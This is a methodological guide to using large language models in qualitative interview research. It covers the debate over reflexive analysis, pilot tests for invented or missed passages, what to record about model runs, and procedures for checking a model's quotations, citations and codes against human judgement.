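The open letter by Jowsey and colleagues, which appeared online in December 2025, rejects generative AI for reflexive analysis. In a blog post, Glessmer (2026) lists its three points: generative AI cannot make meaning, people should do qualitative research, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content. The signatories object even to using it for initial coding. In the passage about Mrs Hale, for example, deciding that "anyway" deserves a code is already an interpretation. If a model decides, the analyst builds themes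 on a reading that no researcher made.

The claim about meaning is hard to test. In *LLMs for qualitative and mixed-methods social network analysis*, Boudourides (2026) defends a similar limit without relying on that claim. Boudourides argues that even if models come to match people at reading context, qualitative method requires the researcher to remain responsible for interpretation. This is a good reason not to use a model for interpretation in a reflexive study, but a weaker reason not to use one for routine work. Boudourides accepts automated coding, unlike the letter.

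Nguyen and Welch, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis* (2026), argue that the way models generate text limits what a researcher can claim to know from their output, and that these limits "cannot be mitigated through technical improvements, prompt engineering, or scaling efforts". That is too strong for quotations, which many recent models copy accurately. It is more plausible for interpretations, where there is no clear evidence of improvement. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Nguyen & Welch (2025)*, highlights another of their warnings, that different prompts produce different results. Two analysts who word a request differently may get different themes from the same interviews, and neither could tell this from their own output.

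De Paoli replies that the critics are asking the wrong question. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its responses instead of settling whether it thinks, and De Paoli similarly asks whether a person and a model together can produce an analysis "close enough" to a human analyst's. De Paoli answers the objection that nobody can see inside a model by saying that people also trust aeroplanes they don't understand. But engineers test aircraft extensively before passengers board, so the comparison supports testing models more than trusting them. The "close enough" standard also suits small q studies better than Big Q ones.

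Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) reply to the letter in *Beyond Binary Positions*. They argue that rejecting generative AI entirely misunderstands current practice and could isolate qualitative research, and they call for critical engagement, knowledge of methods and ethical responsibility instead. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer add in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* that generative AI is a varied set of models, many of them open and configurable, rather than a single method. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns but not its conclusion, and distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led practices.

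The table applies four of these positions to three common tasks. Several entries are inferences from a general argument.

| Position | Extracting passages | Applying a fixed codebook | Generating themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Unacceptable in reflexive work, where choosing passages is part of the analysis | Largely outside the argument about reflexivity, but the environmental and labour objections still apply | Unacceptable in reflexive work |
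| Nguyen and Welch | A better prompt does not remove the need to check the passages | Matching human codes does not show that the model understood the text | A pattern in the output is not knowledge of what participants meant |
| De Paoli | Acceptable if tests show it works | Acceptable if tests show it works | Acceptable if the result is close enough to a human analysis |
| Friese and colleagues | Acceptable if the researcher understands the tool's limits | The same | Acceptable if the researcher engages critically and takes responsibility |

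Applying a fixed codebook is the easiest task to justify, because the team can compare the model's codes with its own. Extracting passages is riskier, because an analyst can quickly reject a wrong passage but will not see one the model missed. Generating themes is the hardest to justify, because a plausible theme can rest on a misreading of any of the twelve interviews.

A reflexive researcher who doesn't accept the letter's position could code the interviews first and then ask a model for passages that contradict the emerging theme. Boudourides describes a similar division of labour, in which the model flags surprises and the researcher explains them. The environmental objection applies to this use too, and is a reason to use ordinary software, such as a word search, where that is good enough.

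### Choosing a bounded task

In *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative Research in Software Engineering*, Ernst and Treude (2026) argue that claims about automating qualitative analysis generalise too far from narrow successes. They want researchers to fit any AI support to the data and the research strategy. One way is to choose a task for which the analyst can say beforehand what a wrong answer would look like.

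"List the passages in which a care worker describes doing something the tablet did not schedule" meets that condition, but "Find the themes in these interviews" does not. Some passages will be borderline, but an analyst can read each one and decide. Checking the output should also take less time than doing the task by hand, or there is little point in delegating it.

Tidying transcripts with a model is risky because the model can add words the speaker never said. Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*, describe a test in which two models corrected the sentence "If the film doesn't arrive on time, it immediately". GPT-4 added "be shown", and GPT-3.5 added "be cancelled". Abdurahman and colleagues treat only GPT-4's version as an error. In an interview, both would be inventions because the speaker never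 supplied the verb, so the sentence should be left unfinished.

### Chat, qualitative software or a script

A researcher can use a model through a chat window, qualitative analysis software, or a script. A script is a short program that sends text to the model and saves the answer. It does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another.

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that the same model may behave differently in a web interface and through an API. The two can differ in their hidden instructions, safety layers and use of memory.

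| Route | What it can record | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The conversation, if the user saves it | Exact model version, hidden instructions, settings, how much of a file the model received |
| Qualitative software with AI features | Documents, codes and the passages attached to them | The model, the prompt the software sends, how it selects text |
| Script with a company's model | Every prompt, answer, date and setting that the script saves | Changes the company makes to the model |
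| Script with a model on the researcher's computer | The same, plus the exact model file | Usually the training data |

Dedicated software keeps codes beside the passages they label, which makes checking easier, but its AI features can be as opaque as a chat window. The University of Surrey's *The AI Dilemma in Qualitative Research* quotes MAXQDA's promise to "automate your coding process". A researcher would need to know which model does the coding, what prompt it is given, and whether it receives whole documents. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies, including one that used the AI features of ATLAS.ti without specifying the model. *Technological reflexivity in practice* (Wheeler, 2026) compares MAXQDA, NVivo and ChatGPT to examine how such tools shape an analysis, which extends reflexivity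 from the analyst to the software.

Chat windows that remember earlier conversations pose a further problem. *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues, warns that material from other chats can influence an answer unless the user turns memory off. If an analyst has spent a week discussing loneliness with a chatbot, its output may then include loneliness as a theme in every interview. Analysts can avoid this by turning memory off and starting a new conversation for each transcript.

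Scripts give more control, though less than they once did. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that some leading models, such as GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. A script can also introduce errors, such as cutting every file off at a fixed length, so it should save the exact text it sends to the model.

Silver, in *What I think about what's happening in the Qual-AI space*, recommends choosing methods that suit the research question and rejects the idea of a single best tool. For the home-care study, a chat window would be enough to test prompts on two interviews. A script would be better for the full set of twelve because it processes every file the same way and keeps a record automatically.

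Participants' consent may already determine what the researcher can give the model. *GUIDE-LLM* asks whether participants explicitly agreed to analysis by a language model, and notes that some companies may log or inspect prompts even when they don't train on them. If the consent form doesn't cover this, the researcher may need new permission or a model that runs locally.

### Preparing the transcripts

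Each passage needs a number and a speaker label before the model sees it. A script should add them, because a model that rewrites the file may change the words. The care worker's answer could look like this:

| Passage | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 03-042 | Care worker 3 | The tablet says twenty minutes for Mrs Hale. My manager says it gives us more time with people. Well. |
| 03-043 | Care worker 3 | I do the pills, I do the dressing, and then I sit down anyway, because she hasn't talked to anybody since Tuesday. I log it as medication. |
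| 03-044 | Care worker 3 | It's fine, you get used to it. |

The first two digits identify the interview, so no two passages in the study share a number. Every passage repeats the speaker's label, which helps if software later separates it from the passages around it. Where the breaks fall also matters, because if "Well." began a new passage, an extract could present the manager's claim without the care worker's doubt. Passages of two or three sentences are usually short enough to find and long enough to understand.

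### One document and one step at a time

The model should receive one interview per request. This keeps the input short and prevents the model from attributing one participant's words to another. However, the model then cannot compare participants, so comparison becomes a separate step, done by the analyst or by a later prompt that works from the extracted passages.

Splitting the steps also has drawbacks. In De Paoli's procedure, the model forms themes from the names and descriptions of the codes, without rereading the interviews. If it had described the Mrs Hale passage as a medication error, it would have treated that description as fact in the later steps. Merging duplicate codes can also erase a distinction, such as the one between "logging talk as medication" and "recording medication late".

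De Paoli reduces this risk by keeping a record of every merge and of the quotations attached to each code. The analyst should also read the output of each step before starting the next, and keep passage numbers attached throughout so that anyone can trace a theme back to what people said.

Software can check between steps whether the model followed simpler instructions. De Paoli asked the model for 14 sub-themes, but the published list has 16. Another prompt told it to group them into ten themes and to use each sub-theme only once. "Barriers to Effective Parenting" appears under two themes, one of which contains nothing else. Without that repeat, there would have been only nine themes. This is one case, but it suggests that asking for a fixed number can encourage padding, so prompts should avoid quotas.

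### Asking for evidence

For the home-care study, a suitable prompt might read:

> Below is one interview, divided into numbered passages. List every passage in which the care worker describes doing something during a visit that the tablet did not schedule. For each one, give the passage number, the speaker and the exact words, copied without changes. Do not use the interviewer's words as evidence. If you are unsure whether a passage fits, list it separately and say why. If no passage fits, answer "not in the text".

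If the model gives only a passage number, a wrong one may go unnoticed, and if it gives only the quoted words, the analyst has to search for them and may find them in the wrong place. When it gives both, a script can compare the words with the numbered passage. The final report should then take its quotation from the transcript, not from the model's answer.

The last instruction makes "nothing found" an acceptable result. Without the option for doubtful cases, the model would have to either leave out a borderline passage or present it as a clear one.

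The same rule should apply to later steps. A proposed theme should come with the passages that support it and any that count against it. For example, "Care workers conceal conversation from their employers" would come with a list of passage numbers. If all the numbers began with 03, the analyst would see that the theme rested on one interview.

### Three tests before the real run

Testing the model on altered copies of a few transcripts can reveal errors that you would miss in a normal run. The three tests below need no special software, and each checks for a different fault.

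**A marker sentence** shows whether the end of a file reached the model. The analyst inserts an unrelated sentence, such as "The green kettle is in the upstairs cupboard", about nine tenths of the way through each file, using a different sentence each time. The analyst then asks the model to quote any sentence that does not belong in the interview.

The wording of that request matters because, if the analyst asks where the kettle is, a retrieval system can search for "kettle" and return that one passage, even if the model never receives the rest of the interview. If the check fails, something went wrong, perhaps a shortened file or a poor search, and the analyst should find out what before going ahead with the run. A pass is weaker evidence, because a kettle stands out in an interview about home care, and a model may pick it up but still miss the less striking passages around it.

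**An absent-topic question** asks about something the interviews don't cover, to test whether the model will report finding nothing. The topics should be plausible, because a model will easily reject a question about something clearly unrelated, such as submarines. The analyst first reads the pilot interviews to confirm that the topics are absent, since a word search for "union" would miss "the rep came round".

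Suppose four pilot interviews never mention union membership, mileage payments, pets, night shifts or uniforms. Asking about each topic in each interview gives 20 questions. If the model answers "not in the text" 17 times and makes up an answer three times, its failure rate is 15 percent. With so few questions, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval runs from about 5 to 36 percent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the questions reuse the same topics and interviews.

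This rate applies only to questions with no answer in the text, so its effect depends on how common those are. Suppose the full study asks about ten topics in each of twelve interviews, 120 questions in all, and the model finds every answer that is in the text.

| Questions with an answer in the text | Questions without one | Expected inventions at 15% | Share of all positive answers that are invented |
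|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 6 | 6 of 86 (7%) |
| 20 | 100 | 15 | 15 of 35 (43%) |

A failure rate that is tolerable for a common topic can ruin the results for a rare one. The analyst should also examine the three inventions. If the model treated real passages about overtime as if they were about night shifts, a clearer definition may help. If it made up quotations, the analyst should suspect a missing file or an unsuitable model.

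After changing the prompt, the analyst needs new questions, since the revised wording may suit only the old ones. Even if the model answers 20 new questions without a failure, that is weak evidence of improvement. If the change had made no difference, all three failures would still fall in the first 20 of the 40 questions about 12 percent of the time. The problem may also remain, because a model with a true failure rate of 14 percent would get through 20 questions without a failure about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 59 questions without a failure.

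**Planted passages** test for omissions. The analyst adds passages that the model should find and counts how many it returns. The passages should vary in position and in how openly they state the point. If the theme is loneliness, one passage might include the words "she's lonely", while another mentions only that a client keeps the radio on for the voices.

If the model finds all five open passages and two of the five indirect ones, the overall rate of 70 percent would hide that it misses most of what people say indirectly. It also helps to include a few decoys that the model should leave out, such as an interviewer asking about loneliness or a care worker repeating her manager's opinion.

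Invented passages tend to be clearer than real speech, so this test is likely to overstate the model's accuracy. A harder test uses real passages that the analyst has already found by reading two interviews closely. Invented passages must also stay out of the study, so the analyst should give them a separate prefix, such as "TEST", and delete the altered files before the real run. Otherwise the analyst could end up publishing an invented quotation.

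The absent-topic and planted-passage tests should be run together. A prompt that stresses "not in the text" may reduce inventions by making the model too quick to report that a topic is absent, and only the planted passages would reveal that.

### What to record

A later reader needs to know what the model received, what it returned and what people did with the result. For the home-care study, the record might contain the following.

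| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider and exact version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20"; for a chat product that shows no version, the name on the screen |
| Dates | The first and last day of each run |
| Access | For example, "API, one separate request per interview, no memory" |
| Prompts | The full text of every version, with the reason for each change |
| Settings | Temperature if adjustable, reasoning effort, output limit, number of runs |
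| Input and output | The numbered files as sent, and the unedited answers |
| Discarded runs | For example, "Run 2 dropped because interview 9 was cut short" |
| Human decisions | For example, "Rejected 'medication error' for 03-043 because nothing went wrong with the pills" |

A model's public name is not enough to identify it, because companies change models without changing the name. Abdurahman and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51.1 percent between March and June 2023, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 3.9. A reader told only that a study used "GPT-4" could not know which version it used. Even when a study gives the exact version, other researchers may be unable to repeat the work once the company withdraws that version, which is why Abdurahman and colleagues favour open models that researchers can download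 and keep.

Researchers often don't report discarded runs, but these can change how a reader judges the result. An analyst who runs a prompt five times and keeps the most appealing themes has selected the findings, even if every quotation is accurate. *GUIDE-LLM* therefore asks whether researchers planned their prompt changes or made them after seeing output. Researchers refined their prompts over several rounds in 49 of the 75 studies reviewed by Kempny and colleagues.

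An agent may write many of its own prompts as it works. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that printing every prompt may then be impractical, and they ask for the fullest alternative, such as source code or configuration files. For interview work, the record should also include the agent's log of the files it opened.

### The state of reporting standards

Published studies often omit this information. Kempny and colleagues reviewed studies up to May 2025 and found that 75 percent reported no settings and 45 percent didn't say how the researchers accessed the model. Sixty-one percent gave their prompts in full or in part. Ninety-seven percent had people check the output in some way, but this is reassuring only if readers can find out what was checked, because approving a list of themes is very different from comparing every quotation with its transcript.

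The usual checklist for interview and focus group studies, the 2007 Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research (COREQ), gives little help. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues, 2025) identifies only one relevant item, which covers the software used to manage the data. Researchers could fully satisfy that item by writing "ChatGPT".

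Fehring and colleagues are developing an extension called COREQ+LLM. They planned to publish it in December 2025, but no final checklist appears to have come out by early December 2026. A conference abstract, *COREQ+LLM*, describes the guideline as "emerging" and reports early agreement among a panel of 141 experts. In June 2026 Kempny and colleagues, who belong to the same project, still wrote of an urgent need for it. Researchers preparing a paper should check for it in the register of the EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research.

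The *GUIDE-LLM* checklist is already available, introduced in a July 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Its 14 items cover the purpose of the model, version and access, prompts, sensitive data, human checks, shared code and competing interests. More than two thirds of an expert panel supported each item, though Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that the panel included some of the checklist's authors.

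The checklist is meant for behavioural and social science in general, so it leaves gaps for interpretive work. It has no item on reflexivity, which COREQ+LLM is due to cover, and no separate item for linking quotations to their sources. It also lists conversation transcripts as optional. Until COREQ+LLM appears, a researcher could use COREQ for the interviews and *GUIDE-LLM* for the model, and add a table that gives the source passage number for every published quotation. The pilot test results would fit under *GUIDE-LLM*'s item on human validation.

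## Checking quotations, attributions and references

Researchers who check a model's quotations from interviews have the complete source. Every genuine quotation from the twelve home-care interviews must appear in the transcripts, which a program can search quickly. Nobody has a complete copy of the published literature, so failing to find a book or article is much weaker evidence that the model invented it than failing to find a quotation in the transcripts.

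### A procedure for quotations

The steps below assume that the transcripts have numbered passages with speaker labels, and that the model gave a passage number and speaker with each quotation.

1. Make search copies of the transcripts and the quotations. In both, reduce every run of spaces or line breaks to one space, and remove capitals and punctuation other than ellipses.
2. Search all the transcripts for each quotation as an exact string. If it contains an ellipsis, split it there and look for the pieces in order within one answer.
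3. For each quotation still missing, find the most similar passage.
4. Sort the quotations into verbatim, altered and fabricated. Put any that the program could not search for, perhaps because a file failed to open, in a separate group called "not checked".
5. Compare the speaker and passage number that the model gave with those in the transcript.
6. Read the surrounding passage and decide whether the quotation still means what the analysis uses it to show.

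A short script can do the searching and compare the speakers. A person has to judge the near matches and read the surrounding passages.

### What each step can miss

Standardising the text prevents false alarms, but it also hides differences in punctuation that can matter, such as the full stop in "Well. I do the pills". A genuine quotation that runs from passage 03-042 into 03-043 will still look altered unless the search copy joins consecutive passages by the same speaker.

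Searching the source for a quotation's exact words takes little effort and catches many errors. Product Talk's *Hallucination*, a glossary entry for product teams, describes how Teresa Torres used ChatGPT to turn seventeen interview transcripts into stories. ChatGPT invented details such as a participant's job title, and it merged two statements into a quotation with a new meaning. Torres then wrote a program that checks whether each quotation appears in the transcript. It catches merged quotations but not invented job titles, because those aren't quotations.

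A quotation can also match the source word for word but mislead because the model cut it short. If a care worker says "My manager says it gives us more time with people", and the model quotes only "it gives us more time with people", the manager's view appears to be the care worker's own. A program can flag quotations that start or stop in the middle of a sentence, though many of these will be harmless.

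Programs often measure similarity by edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or change to turn one text into the other. Without punctuation, the care worker's words "and then I sit down anyway, because she hasn't talked to anybody since Tuesday" have 76 characters. Dropping "anyway" and a space removes 7 of them, so the altered version is still 91 percent similar. Dropping "not" from a sentence of that length would leave it about 95 percent similar. The score is therefore useful for finding the right passage, but not for deciding whether a change matters. The program should show both versions side by side, with added and missing words marked.

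A quotation made by joining two distant passages may not closely resemble either. Searching for runs of three words, as Jowsey and colleagues did by hand, can find the two halves.

Whether a quotation counts as altered depends partly on the study's rules. *RAELM* (2026), which evaluates a design methodology through fourteen interviews, removes filler words and false starts from its quotations without marking the cuts. It marks any other omission with an ellipsis and added words with square brackets. Dropping an "um" is acceptable under these rules, but a discourse analyst might count it as an alteration, since hesitation can be part of the evidence. The team should write down its rules before sorting the quotations, so that nobody invents a rule later to excuse a convenient quotation.

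Comparing speaker labels can reveal when an interviewer's question has been presented as a participant's view, but not when a participant is reporting what someone else said. For example, the transcript correctly labels "it gives us more time with people" as care worker 3's words, but she is reporting her manager's claim. The labels can also be wrong, especially when software has transcribed a group discussion, so it is worth checking the recording when an attribution looks odd.

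### A genuine quotation used against its context

The hardest case is a genuine quotation, from the right speaker and the right passage, that passes every automatic check but does not mean what the analyst uses it to show. In *Multimorbidity and AI-enabled health and social care*, a participant says of a past event, "you can only move forward, can't you?" The model described this as "quiet resignation". The research team reread the wider transcript, judged that the model had overstated the emotional tone, and dropped the interpretation. The quotation alone would not have been enough to judge the interpretation, because resignation is a reasonable reading of it out of context.

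To check for this, the analyst should first write down the claim that the quotation supports. For "It's fine, you get used to it", the claim might be "Care workers accept the schedule." The analyst then reads the interviewer's question, the whole answer, and any later point where the care worker returns to the subject. Here the answer alone casts doubt on the claim, because the care worker has just described ignoring the schedule and logging a conversation as medication.

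Reading more of the transcript cannot recover a tone of voice that the transcriber did not record, and careful readers may still disagree about what a quotation means. If they do, the report can keep the quotation but should not present it as clear evidence for one reading.

### An example with 273 quotations

De Paoli's reanalysis of the parenting interviews produced 273 quotations. The example below uses a set of the same size, but its results are all invented.

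| Check | Settled by the program | Left for a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 228 | 0 | 228 verbatim |
| Search in pieces, split at ellipses | 12 | 0 | 12 verbatim, with marked omissions |
| Similar passage found | 0 | 27 | 5 tidied within the study's rules, 22 altered |
| No similar passage found | 0 | 4 | 4 fabricated |
| File failed to open | 0 | 2 | 2 verbatim, once someone reloads the file |
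| Speaker and passage number | 250 | 19 | 8 are the interviewer's words, 2 another participant's, and 9 have only a wrong number |
| Context | 0 | 261 | Depends on the claim each quotation supports |

The program settles the wording of 240 of the 273 quotations (88 percent) and leaves 33 for a person to check, which takes about half an hour at a minute each. The speaker check covers the 269 quotations that exist in some form and leaves 19 to look up.

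Checking context takes the most time. After the analyst removes the four fabrications and the interviewer's eight remarks, 261 quotations remain, and no program can settle whether any of them means the same thing in context. Reading them all in context, at two minutes each, would take almost nine hours. If the report will print only 40, reading those takes 80 minutes.

The analyst can easily correct the 22 altered quotations from the transcript, but should then check whether the restored words still support the claim. If the model had dropped "anyway" from the passage about Mrs Hale, restoring it would strengthen the theme about hidden company. But if the model had dropped "my manager says", restoring it would invalidate a theme about care workers who like the tablet.

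### What a sample can show

Because reading in context is slow, researchers often check a sample. Suppose the true error rate is *p* and the analyst checks *n* quotations chosen at random. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent level:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

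| Quotations checked, with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

De Paoli checked 21 of the 273 quotations and found none fabricated. If the sample was random, as many as 34 of the 273 (about 12 percent) could still be fabricated. De Paoli notes in a footnote that a sample of this size has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and that the aim was not to prove a hypothesis.

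A sample with no errors can show that errors are uncommon, but it is almost useless for showing that there are none. In the invented example, four of the 273 quotations are fabricated, and a random sample of 21 would miss all four 72 percent of the time. If only one were fabricated, the analyst would have to check 260 quotations to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

The formula applies only when the sample contains no errors. A single error among 21 raises the upper limit to about 21 percent. The formula also assumes that errors occur independently, but a missing file may produce a cluster of them. In the Copilot test, one data set produced only correct quotations and another produced no correct ones. The sample should therefore include quotations from every interview, and an error in quoting one interview is a reason to check everything the model took from it.

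A program can check the wording and speaker of every quotation almost as quickly as it can check a sample of 21, so there is no good reason to sample for these checks. A person should read in context every quotation that the report prints or a theme depends on. Sampling is reasonable for the rest, such as the hundreds of passages that a model has filed under routine codes and nobody intends to quote.

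### Invented references in published papers

A model may also cite literature that the researcher never supplied, for example in a background section on home care. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of invented citations, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers. They estimate that these four collections gained at least 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

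The team looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and allowed small differences such as up to three changed characters or a missing subtitle. This matched 95.1 percent of references. The team then used GPT-4o-mini to remove items that were not academic works and to re-extract some garbled titles, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar.

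Some references still had no match, but a small, steady share had been untraceable even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because of obscure journals and garbled entries. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase above that share as invented. By August 2025, they estimated that invented references made up 0.21 percent of references in bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent in arXiv and 1.91 percent in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities.

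To test the method, eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, without using language models. Zhao and colleagues report that the share the students judged to be invented agreed with the estimate, within the margin of error, for all four collections. This supports the totals, but the method cannot show whether a particular reference is invented, because some unmatched works are real.

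The total could be too high or too low. The data end in August 2025, so the figure for the year includes four months projected from a growth curve. The method also checks only titles, so it would accept a reference with a real title and false authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found one such reference, which gave the correct conference but had every author's name wrong.

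*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues (2026) found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in PubMed Central. This is about 0.004 percent, far below the 0.27 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimate for the same collection. The periods differ, but most of the gap probably comes from how the references were selected. Topaz and colleagues could check only references with an identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to an article), so their count excludes invented references without one. According to *Practical Neurology*, their validation measured how many flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones the method missed.

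### Invented references straight from models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) measures what models produce, whereas audits of published papers measure the errors that remain after authors and editors have had a chance to remove them. Naser asked ten models without search tools for references on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and collected 69,557 citations. The main prompt told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight.

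A program looked up each citation in three databases and gave it a score out of 100. Title similarity counted for 60 points, the authors for 20 and the year for 20. Citations with at least 80 points counted as real, and the rest counted as hallucinated in the headline rates, which range from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The cutoff inflates these figures. More than half of the "hallucinated" citations (58.3 percent) scored between 65 and 79. When another model with web search checked 75 citations from that range, it found 71 to be real. Counting everything above 65 as real lowers the overall rate from 42 to 17 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 56.8 to 22.8 percent. The program also made mistakes below 65, where 8 of 75 sampled citations turned out to be real. It can also accept a citation with false details, because a real title with the right year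 and entirely invented authors scores exactly 80.

The models hallucinated 74.1 percent of citations when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0 percent when it asked for foundational work. Both figures exceed most of the models' overall rates, probably because those include prompts that supplied a list of real papers. All ten models did worse on recent work, which fits the idea that they recall widely discussed papers best. Naser left out the largest models of the time, so the rates describe smaller ones working from memory.

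### How often the checkers are wrong

Several free tools now check reference lists automatically. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes one that looks up each reference in three databases within seconds. Badalova and Mayr tested it and four others on 104 references they had verified by hand. Seventy-one were sound, and the other 33 were invented or had faults such as a wrong title or DOI.

| Tool | Faulty references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
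|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 references were faulty, RefChecker would flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 500 sound ones. The computing education audit had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its first pass flagged 464 references as suspicious, and manual checking confirmed only 30 of them as hallucinated.

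A program's mistakes can produce an entire finding. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0 percent of citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter rechecked the data after a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's other numbers. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports a fabrication rate of 0.14 percent, or 13 of 9,012 references.

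The original program read the references from PDF files. Where the space after a DOI was missing, it joined the DOI to the next words and reported a broken link. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated, and nine of the 13 fabricated citations were in papers it had failed to read.

Anyone searching transcripts extracted from PDFs should expect the same trouble with lost spaces. If a program flags a quarter of a model's quotations as invented, the analyst should look at ten of them before believing the result.

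The fabrications İlter did find were hard to detect. Nine were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One gave the correct preprint number for a real paper, "Self-Refine", but with invented authors and an altered title. Anyone who clicked the link would have found a paper on the right subject. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, partly because some of the altered titles no longer led to the real paper. İlter made the final judgements with help from Claude, and no second person checked them.

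### Confirming that a work exists and supports the claim

A reference list is usually short enough for a person to check every entry. These steps combine the lessons of the audits:

1. Open the DOI or other identifier, and compare the title, all the authors, the journal and the year with the reference. A working link is not enough.
2. If there is no identifier, or it leads elsewhere, search for the title in at least two databases. Then look at the journal's or publisher's own listing for that year.
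3. Record the result as "confirmed", "real but with errors", "not found" or "not checked".
4. Open the work, find the passage that supports the claim, and write down the page.

The first step would expose a citation that Nature (2026) described. The citation's title resembled the title of a researcher's 2021 preprint, but it named the wrong journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

A reference can appear in someone else's paper and still be invented. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints with untraceable references, and estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. Google Scholar also lists works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented work can get its own entry. The team therefore accepted such an entry only if at least three papers had cited the work.

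The separate results in the third step prevent unfair conclusions. İlter found 19 genuine works that were missing from the databases, and theses, workshop papers and technical reports are often absent. Ordinary carelessness is also common. CIDRAP reports that reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, so a wrong year is poor evidence that a model invented the work. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) uses a stricter standard for conference papers, counting a reference as hallucinated only if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong.

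The last step, checking that a source supports the claim it is cited for, takes longest, and none of these audits attempted it. Zhao and colleagues believe that citing a real work for a claim it does not make is more common than citing an invented work. No reliable automatic test for this error exists yet. For example, a model might cite Braun and Clarke's 2006 article for the statement that themes emerge from the data. Every detail of the reference could be correct, but Braun and Clarke argue in the article that analysts build themes. As with a quotation from an interview, someone has to read enough of the source to understand its argument.

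## Checking codes against human judgement

A program can check a quotation against the transcript, but no file records whether "I log it as medication" counts as a workaround. A team that wants to check a model's codes therefore has to produce its own standard, usually a set of reference labels, which are the codes that trained people assign to a sample of passages. Such labels suit small q studies but not Big Q ones.

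Suppose the home-care study has grown from twelve interviews to 100, which contain 21,300 passages. A model decides whether each passage should get the code "workaround", which applies when a care worker does something during a visit that was not on the tablet's schedule. The team wants to report how common workarounds are and whether some care workers mention them more than others. All the figures for this study are invented.

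### Building the reference labels

The sample should be random and include passages the model left uncoded. People who check only the passages marked "workaround" will find the ones the model marked wrongly but none of the ones it missed.

At least two people should then code the sample separately, without seeing the model's answers. A coder who has seen that the model labelled a passage "workaround" may look for reasons to agree, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. Comparing the two coders' answers also shows how hard the task is. If they disagree on a tenth of the passages, the model's average agreement with them cannot exceed 95 percent, because it can match at most one of them on each disputed passage.

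Before anyone discusses the differences, the team should record how often the coders agreed. The coders can then settle each difference by discussing it or asking a third person to decide, and add the reason to the codebook, the document that defines the codes. Two coders can make the same mistake, which an expert will not see if the team sends only the disputed passages, as many teams do. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) therefore proposes a method that requires the expert to review some of the agreed passages too, chosen at random with a known probability.

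The team needs one sample for improving the prompt and another for testing it. If twenty equally good prompts were each right 90 percent of the time and made unrelated errors, the best would score about 95 percent on a sample of 100 passages by luck. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the best prompt's score is still too high. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes a workflow in Python and R for improving prompts without this kind of overfitting.

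Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, kept the two samples separate. For a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, they used 573 news reports to find faults in the definitions and 1,045 others to test the revisions, and they did not use the test results to change the wording.

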